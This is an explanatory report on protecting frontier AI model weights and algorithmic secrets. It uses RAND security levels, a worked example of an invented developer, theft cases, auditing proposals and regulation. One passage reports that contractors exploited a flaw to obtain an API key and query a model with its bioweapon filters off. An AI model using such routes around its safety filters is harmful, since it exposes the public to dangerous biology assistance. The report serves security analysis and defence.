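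They argued more about whether protecting the secrets was worth the lost productivity. Those who wanted strong security mostly accepted that it would greatly reduce productivity, and those who stressed this loss mostly accepted that the security was needed to stop the strongest attackers. RAND's framework can't settle the disagreement, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately don't estimate how much harm the theft of any secret would do, and they leave each developer to decide which secrets are sensitive.

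### One secret in six places

The ISLs describe the defences of a whole organisation rather than matching particular controls to particular kinds of secret, because one secret can exist in several forms. A training recipe, for example, can be in code, in a document and in its developers' heads at once. Encrypting the code would not stop a thief from stealing the document or getting a developer to talk.

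The same difficulty affects an asset register. Calder's first attempt has one row, "training recipe, in the code repository". After asking around, the analyst finds six forms of it (all invented):

| Form | Location | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Repository and laptops | 20 researchers, a coding assistant |
| Design notes | Document system | The same 20 |
| Settings files | Training cluster | 15 operators |
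| Discussion | Chat service | 35 people in the channel, the vendor |
| Slides | Board papers | Six directors and their assistants |
| Memory | Wherever people go | 20 researchers, four who have left |

If Calder gave the recipe only one row, it would encrypt the repository and consider the recipe protected. But using six rows for each of 40 secrets leaves it with 240 rows to keep up to date, and some of what they describe, such as the chat channel, changes within a week.

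The extra rows do little harm to the arithmetic. Suppose the recipe is worth $250 million to Calder and each form has a 3% chance of leaking this year. Adding up the six rows gives an expected loss of $45 million. The correct figure, which counts the loss only once if several forms leak, is

(1 − 0.97⁶) × $250 million ≈ $42 million.

As with the copies of the weights, securing one place perfectly would help only slightly. Securing the repository perfectly would lower the chance of a leak from about 17% to 14%.

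The memory row is harder to fill in. If 15% of the researchers leave each year, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 20 will leave within a year. Nearly all who leave will have the right to do so, and most will try to keep their promises. Yet they can't unlearn the recipe, and it will influence what they try first in their new jobs. Because Calder can't delete a memory as it can a spare copy of the weights, it can only limit how many people learn the recipe, which requires compartments.

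A good register is also dangerous, because a thief who found a list of Calder's 40 best ideas and their locations would hardly need to explore the network. RAND treats the key that links codewords to their contents as sensitive, and Calder should treat this part of its register the same way. Calder could list the value of each secret under its codeword in one short central list, and have each compartment keep its own record of people and places.

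### What eight months of progress are worth

Although RAND doesn't price secrets, its study contains a number that Calder can use. Between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. That is close to a threefold gain each year. If a thief is *m* months behind Calder in technique and steals everything needed to catch up, the saving on a training run that would otherwise cost *C* is

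*C* × (1 − 2^(−*m*/8)).

Calder's run cost $500 million, so eight months' worth of secrets would save a thief $250 million on a run of that size. Progress may have become faster since. In December 2025, Epoch AI put it at about sixfold a year, though that figure is highly uncertain. The two rates give:

| Months of progress stolen | Halving every eight months | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $146 million | $225 million |
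| 8 | $250 million | $349 million |
| 12 | $323 million | $417 million |

Unlike a stolen model, stolen secrets keep saving the thief money on new training runs. Suppose the thief trains one such model a year, and the chance that they would still lack the techniques without the theft halves each year. The expected savings are $250 million, then $125 million, then $62.5 million and so on, for a total of $500 million, the price of a complete training run.

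These are the thief's savings. Calder could lose less if the thief is a state that doesn't compete for customers, or more if the thief is a rival that spends the savings on a better model.

The estimate is probably too high in one respect, because the averages include techniques that developers published. If half of the last eight months' progress came from open papers, Calder's secrets account for only four months of it, worth $146 million at the slower rate. A thief also can't use every technique, since some work only on certain hardware or with certain data.

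RAND's own averages suggest that stealing eight months of algorithmic secrets would save a rival with plenty of chips about three months, much less than the years RAND warns adversaries could save. The computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. With a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, effective computing power grows about fifteenfold a year and doubles roughly every three months. Eight months of secrets are worth one doubling. Saving years is more plausible for a country that can't buy more chips, because it has no other way to get the doubling.

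### Thefts that came to light

The best-documented recent case is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. Prosecutors eventually counted more than 1,000 files on Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The files mostly contain know-how about hardware and clusters, so they are a borderline case under RAND's definition.

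Ding meanwhile founded a company in China that proposed to build systems for training large models. The company only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, according to one of its documents quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's badge to make it seem that Ding was at the office while he was in China.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge let the theft counts stand but threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

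*Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026) reports that prosecutors asked for a sentence of nearly six years. The defence asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* puts the restitution at just over $189,000. Ding is appealing. In October, the US sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

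Google still had every file, so the case raises the same question about loss that Calder's analyst faces. Ding's lawyer said at the trial that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). If that is true, a register of losses would have no entries if it included only secrets that a rival had used, and more than 1,000 if it included every copy outside the company. Calder should use the second definition, because by the time it can prove that a rival has used a secret, it can do very little about it.

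RAND cites Ding's indictment as an example of the danger from former employees. But he began copying files about a year and a half before he left, so an exit interview would have come too late. The ISL3 controls that stop people from moving secret files to unapproved cloud storage fit the case better.

An older Google case ended similarly. Anthony Levandowski, who took confidential information about the company's self-driving cars and later became an Uber executive, pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, the court ordered him to pay a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution in addition to the jail term. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Restitution in the two cases totals less than $1 million, so Calder can't expect the courts to cover a $250 million loss.

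The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker broke into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and took details from employees' discussions about the company's technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. OpenAI told its staff at the time but not the public.

All three cases left records on a computer, which is partly why they are known, whereas a researcher who explains a technique over dinner leaves no such record. The known cases therefore can't show whether RAND's experts were right to worry most about human intelligence, and counting them would badly understate how often know-how leaks.

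### The case for publishing

Many AI researchers think developers should share more of what they know. RAND takes no side on which secrets a developer should keep, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the wider question highly contested. Their examples support the case for openness, because the transformer, RLHF and the other techniques in their appendix all come from published research. Calder and its rivals built their models largely from such work. If everyone had kept their best ideas secret since 2017, each developer would have had to rediscover most of them.

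Some techniques also make models safer, so keeping them secret can harm the public. RAND describes RLHF as a way to improve both how useful a model is and how well it follows its developer's intentions. A company that had kept RLHF to itself would have gained an advantage, but everyone else's models would have been worse behaved.

Secrecy also buys less time than it seems to, because other people may have the same idea. Suppose each of Calder's four main rivals has a 5% chance every month of discovering a given technique unaided. After *t* months, the chance that none of them has it is

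0.95^(4*t*).

The chance that no rival has found the technique falls below one half in about three and a half months. The secret keeps some value after the first rival finds it, because any particular rival would still have an even chance of lacking the technique after 13 months. But even perfect security could not have preserved Calder's lead for long. RAND cites DeepSeek to show how much clever algorithms can make up for a shortage of hardware. DeepSeek developed at least some of those algorithms itself, so the example is at least as good evidence for independent discovery as for the risk of theft.

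The controls themselves can slow research down. Suppose ISL4 made Calder's research 20% slower, and all its efficiency gains came from that research. After a year it would have made 9.6 months of progress instead of 12, and a $500 million training run would need

2^(2.4/8) ≈ 1.23

times as much computing power, or $116 million more. If the controls cut the yearly chance of losing eight months of secrets from 10% to 2%, they would deny a thief $20 million on average. On these invented figures, Calder would pay nearly six times as much for secrecy as the thief would have saved on the next run. In a separate study of how governments might regulate AI security, RAND warned that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and put up barriers for small firms.

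The best arguments for secrecy concern particular techniques. A method that improves medical reasoning and one that makes it easier to build a weapon both count as algorithmic secrets, but hardly anyone thinks a developer should publish the second. RAND suggests watching post-training and inference techniques especially closely. Many require few resources to apply, so a small group could use them to make a freely available model more dangerous without training its own. The $20 million in the calculation does not include this kind of harm.

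A developer can't always tell at first which kind of technique it has found. Calder can keep a new method within one team for six months and then publish it, but it can't make the method secret again once it's published. A short delay therefore makes sense for any technique whose uses are unclear. During the delay, ISL2's informal need-to-know rule is enough to keep the method from casual attackers, though a state that wanted it badly could probably still get it.

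## Choosing a security target and checking that it is met

Calder's register now covers its weights, flows and secrets, with rough (still invented) figures for most of them. The company has to decide what to do about them, and some of its options look good by either method.

### A measure both methods support

Seventy researchers can read the 15 fine-tuned variants on the research cluster with an ordinary login. Calder could move the variants into central storage and let the researchers use them through an interface that prevents copying. Suppose this costs $15 million a year, mostly in lost research time.

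An analyst with a register would compare that cost with the loss avoided. Cutting the number of people who can read weights from 80 to ten lowers the yearly chance that an insider tries to take them from 7.7% to 1%. If half of these attempts would succeed, the yearly chance of theft falls by about 3.3 percentage points. Since a theft would cost Calder itself $2 billion, this reduces its expected loss by $67 million a year, more than four times the cost of the measure, even without counting the harm to others.

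An analyst who uses security levels gets the same answer with less work. Calder wants to stop crime syndicates and insiders, so it needs SL3, which calls for central storage and an interface that makes copying difficult. Calder's main storage already meets SL3, but the research cluster doesn't.

The two methods will probably give the same answer for most cheap measures, because the lower levels contain the cheaper controls and a theft would be so expensive that nearly any cheap control is worth buying. Calder can implement these while it debates the rest.

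### A measure they disagree about

By Calder's earlier figures, SL4 costs $400 million a year and, with one serious attempt a year, cuts the chance of a theft by 15 percentage points. That reduces Calder's own expected losses by only $300 million a year, so SL3 is the better choice if the register counts only those losses. Under the level method, the board decides that a standard operation by a leading state must fail. Calder therefore needs SL4 and pays whatever the controls cost.

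The board has still put a price on a theft, perhaps without noticing. Anyone can work it out:

lowest loss that justifies the controls = yearly cost ÷ fall in the yearly chance of a theft.

For SL4 this is $400 million ÷ 0.15, or about $2.7 billion. Calder's own loss is $2 billion, so SL4 only makes sense if the board takes responsibility for at least $670 million of the harm to others. Directors who don't know how often foreign spies will attack may still have a firm view on whether $2.7 billion is too high or too low. If they accept the full $100 billion estimate of harm to others, the conflict disappears, because SL4 then saves $15.3 billion a year.

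Neither calculation shows whether Calder can afford SL4. Selling a million tokens a second at $50 per million brings in about $1.58 billion a year, and running the model costs $630 million. If staff cost $300 million and Calder trains one $500 million model a year, it has about $150 million left. SL4 would turn that into a loss of about $250 million, which could ruin Calder even though the benefit to the world is nearly forty times what SL4 costs.

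Calder would have to raise its prices by about 16% to break even, and customers might leave for a developer that had stayed at SL3. Governments could help by offering cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to developers that reach a given security level, as Thiergart (2025) suggested in *Security*, a talk she gave as co-lead of the SL5 Task Force. Calder can also reduce the cost by narrowing what the SL4 controls cover.

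### Using the register and the levels together

In a combined procedure, Calder first uses the register to find and rank its assets. It then sets a security level for each asset and goes back through the register to look for routes that bypass those levels.

After ranking the rows, Calder can see which copies it doesn't need. It deletes the early checkpoints, sends an engineer to watch the testing firm delete its copy, and persuades the bank to use the model through Calder's servers. It moves the variants and the remaining checkpoints into central storage. If two of the six cloud data centres can handle all the customers, the weights are now in four places instead of 12. With a 5% chance of a usable flaw in each place, a thief who examines them all first has a 19% chance of finding a way in, down from 46%, and Calder hasn't yet bought any SL4 controls.

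The next step is to set the levels. RAND's mixed target of SL4 for weights and ISL2 for algorithmic secrets fits Calder's figures, because ISL4 would cost the company far more in slower research than it would deny a thief. The plan looks like this:

| Asset | Attacker to stop | Target | Main route left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in four places | Leading state, standard operation | SL4 | Staff and suppliers of the cloud providers |
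| Keys and administrators' accounts | The same | SL4 | Two administrators working together |
| Algorithmic secrets | Professional opportunist | ISL2 | A state that wants the secrets; people who leave |
| Research assistant | Leading state for the file; opportunist for its knowledge | SL4 and ISL2 | 600 people who can question it |
| Answers sold to customers | Rival that distils | No level fits | Linked accounts |

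The last column comes from the final search, which found two problems with the mixed target. A state that can't get the weights may go after the secrets instead, and ISL2 can be expected to stop only an attacker with about $10,000 to spend. Eight months of secrets would save that state $250 million on one large training run. Calder should therefore put the two or three secrets a state would most want in stricter compartments and keep the rest at ISL2.

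The other problem is that some secrets help an attacker reach the weights. Calder might file the design of its storage system under ordinary engineering know-how, where a much weaker attacker could read it. Thiergart warned that stolen algorithmic secrets can also lead to better-informed sabotage. A simple rule deals with most such cases:

level for an asset = the highest level among the asset itself and everything it unlocks.

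The rule puts Calder's encryption keys at SL4 even though they are worth nothing alone. It works less well for something that helps an attacker only a little, since almost every document at Calder would do that, so an analyst has to decide how much help counts as unlocking.

An incident at Anthropic shows why the final search has to include routes that don't involve copying the weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets software query a model. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, so the incident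 could have happened even with a perfect score for weight security.

Calder won't be able to close every route, so it should record each one it leaves open and name the person who accepted the risk.

### What an outsider should ask for

If Calder announces that it has reached SL4, outsiders can't tell whether this applies to one storage system or to every copy. Calder could more usefully claim that a standard operation by a leading state has less than a 5% chance of copying readable weights of the current model from any of the four places that hold them. It would also state that the claim excludes older models, distillation, stolen accounts that can only query the model, and top-priority operations by the strongest states.

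Critics could dispute every part of Anthropic's security promise. They might ask why it excludes older models when these can still do harm. The exclusions need as much attention as the promise, because a company can make almost any security claim true by excluding enough. But stating exclusions also makes a company easier to criticise. Outsiders can challenge the ones Anthropic has stated, but OpenAI's framework gives them none to challenge because it names no class of attacker.

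Evidence for the claim should come from tests that imitate the attacker named in it. RAND's classes can be used to check roughly whether a test does so. If Calder hires three testers for two weeks, they put in six person-weeks of work, compared with about 170 for an OC3 syndicate of ten people working for four months and 5,200 for an OC4 operation with 100 people working for a year. The test is comparable to a small OC2 operation. If the testers fail, that is decent evidence that Calder can stop a lone professional, but almost none that it can stop a state.

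Calder can make a short test more demanding by giving the testers what a stronger attacker would spend months obtaining, such as an employee's password, the network plans or control of one server. The testers then start near the end of the attack. The test report should state what they received, how long they had and what stopped them. But commercial testers can't legally bribe a chip supplier's engineer, so outsiders have to rely on government exercises or expert judgement for that part of an SL4 claim.

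### When a target goes out of date

A target depends on facts that change, so Calder should decide in advance which events will make it look again:

| Event | What Calder has to check |
|---|---|
| A new model passes a capability threshold | The harm from a theft and the choice of attacker |
| A partner, customer or evaluator gains access | The lists of places and people |
| Researchers find a better way to compress weights | Limits on outgoing data |
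| Attackers get better tools | The classes behind every level |
| Someone breaks in, or nearly does | Every asset on the intruder's route |

Better tools may already have made RAND's attacker classes a less reliable guide to what attackers can do, because RAND defined the classes largely by people, time and money. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) argues that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individual attackers. If one person with AI agents can do the work of ten professionals, a defence that used to stop an amateur with $1,000 may no longer do so, even though the amateur still belongs to OC1.

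Anthropic drew this conclusion from attacks it had detected on its own models, so it may not hold for attackers in general. AI also can't replace some of what a state has, such as spies and access to telephone networks, so the change is likely to matter most at the lower levels. Calder should define its target by what an attacker can do, and use head counts and budgets only as a guide.

A possible threat to encryption may give Calder another reason to revisit its register. According to Daily Sabah, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December 2026 that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, although a joint statement with other officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. The NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

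Calder can't tell from this whether its own disks are at risk. But its register lists several copies as safe because they are encrypted, including any backup disk a courier has lost. Calder should find out which encryption method protects each copy, and replace any method that experts no longer trust. It can't replace the encryption on a lost disk, which is another reason to keep that disk in the register.

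### What the 2025 grading measured

Most outsiders can see only a company's published safety framework. The 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded 12 such frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

Security against theft falls under what the study calls "risk treatment", along with safeguards against misuse and positive evidence of safety. The median score there was 21%. A company that copied the best practice from each of the others would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall without new research.

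The graders wanted each company to specify in its framework how effective its defences must be once a model reaches a given level of danger, and to explain why that would keep the remaining risk acceptable. This is close to the combined procedure, since the level of danger concerns consequences and the required effectiveness is a security target. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Without a stated limit, outsiders cannot check whether SL3 or SL4 is enough. Calder's board can use its $2.7 billion calculation to produce one.

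An important limitation, which the study acknowledges, is that it graded written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. A developer with a precise policy that nobody follows would score well. This makes it worrying that seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. Their frameworks gave outsiders no sign that an internal auditor was checking whether staff kept the commitments.

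### What an auditor could verify

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. The audits would explicitly cover model theft. Auditors would compare a company's systems with its own policies, the law and industry best practice, and would examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally.

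For Calder, that could mean matching the register against storage logs, interviewing the custodians and checking that two people actually approve each copy. An auditor who saw only central storage could honestly report that it met SL4 without learning about the bank. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which someone judges a whole organisation by one part of it.

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade how much confidence an audit deserves. They are separate from security levels, since an excellent audit could show that a company's security is weak. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company gives them. AAL-2 involves more access, less trust in the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal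 for the leading developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

Calder's SL4 claim would therefore depend on an audit that couldn't fully rule out a cover-up. This matters less for an honest developer that has lost track of a copy, which is probably the more common problem.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. If Calder's auditor assumed there were four places and Calder opened a fifth, the SL4 finding would expire that day. This might make a company slower to tell its auditor about changes, so the proposal also includes automated monitoring.

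Anthropic has started a version of this. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company has embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with "employee-like access" to its models. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR had already reviewed internal data and interviewed staff to estimate how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Reviewing weight security would need different expertise, but this example suggests that a developer can give outsiders access without halting its work.

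Payment is a weak point because Anthropic itself pays Accenture for the evaluation, as *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. There were also no standards for the work when the arrangement began. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from the industry. They also want a body modelled on the one that oversees American financial auditors, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

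Evaluators are also a security risk. If Calder gave 20 of them read access to the weights, it would have 30 people with that access, after just cutting the number to ten. Few checks need read access, so most evaluators can query the model through the restricted interface and read sensitive documents on Calder's premises. Each evaluator should have an entry in the register.

### What the law asks

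Laws mostly require developers to describe their security. The EU's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and they can show compliance by signing its Code of Practice and giving the EU AI Office a safety framework. The Code is closer to the level method than to a register. Under the Code, each signatory sets a security goal that takes the model's abilities into account and names the attackers its defences should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The signatory chooses whether to add state attackers, so two companies can both comply while setting very different targets.

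California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use internally. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders, but the Act sets no minimum level of protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear.

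A $1 million fine is 0.25% of what SL4 would cost Calder in a year. Since the fine is for breaking promises the company wrote itself, Calder's lawyers might also advise it to promise less. A law that set a minimum security level would avoid this, but legislators would have to choose which attacker every developer must defend against, including developers whose models can do little harm.

The definition of an incident matters too. SB 53 counts theft of weights as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury. If a state stole Calder's model and used it quietly, the theft might never meet that condition. Anthropic's June proposal for legislation (2026) counts any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is harmed. This rule is better for a regulator that wants warning, because by the time harm appears, nobody can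 undo the theft.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay on 30 November 2026 that regulators should be able to block the training or internal use of a model whose risks they consider unacceptable, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Under such a law, a developer would have to meet its security target before the weights existed.

### Where the companies stand

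The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah noted that Reuters couldn't verify the report and that neither company immediately replied to it.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, as saying that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen said that resisting a state would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow development. She thinks the companies also need classified threat assessments and expert help from the government. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the companies could do much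 more and should be required to.

Anthropic disputed the assessments because RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The objection is partly fair, because someone without access can't count the copies of a model or test the controls around them, and could easily be wrong about whether a company is at SL3 or a little below it.

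Gupta reports that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had already acknowledged in August that the company's protections weren't sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. The company thought no leading developer had reached that standard. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminals, so weakness against sophisticated insiders could by itself put a company just below that level. The two sides mostly disagree about a small difference in rating and, more importantly, neither claims that Anthropic could reliably stop a leading state.

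An earlier estimate suggests slow progress. In May 2025, Thiergart gave her own estimate that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4 and some much further behind. She didn't rate companies by name. If she and the Financial Times's sources are both roughly right, the two leading companies have gained at most about one level in a year and a half. RAND estimates that implementing the full set of SL3 controls takes six to 12 months, so a company that started when they came out in August 2026 could finish by August 2027.

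OpenAI has made some of the relevant changes. Babel's *FT* relays a Financial Times account from 2025 that the company blocks all internet connections by default to protect its weights and keeps much of its technology on isolated systems. It also restricts who may know about new algorithms. Employees working on its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in a shared office. This is the kind of compartmentalisation RAND recommends, at roughly ISL2 or ISL3, though the rule depends on people remembering it.

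Anthropic is protecting its weights first and its algorithmic secrets second, much as in RAND's mixed target. Mathur reports that the company has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect those secrets. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain, but it suggests that a register of known weaknesses made a year earlier would have been badly incomplete.

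The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve weight security and alignment. In the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard, not to any incident. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. The quoted passage doesn't specify a class of attacker or a security level, so outsiders will have to take Anthropic's word for when it has met the standard.
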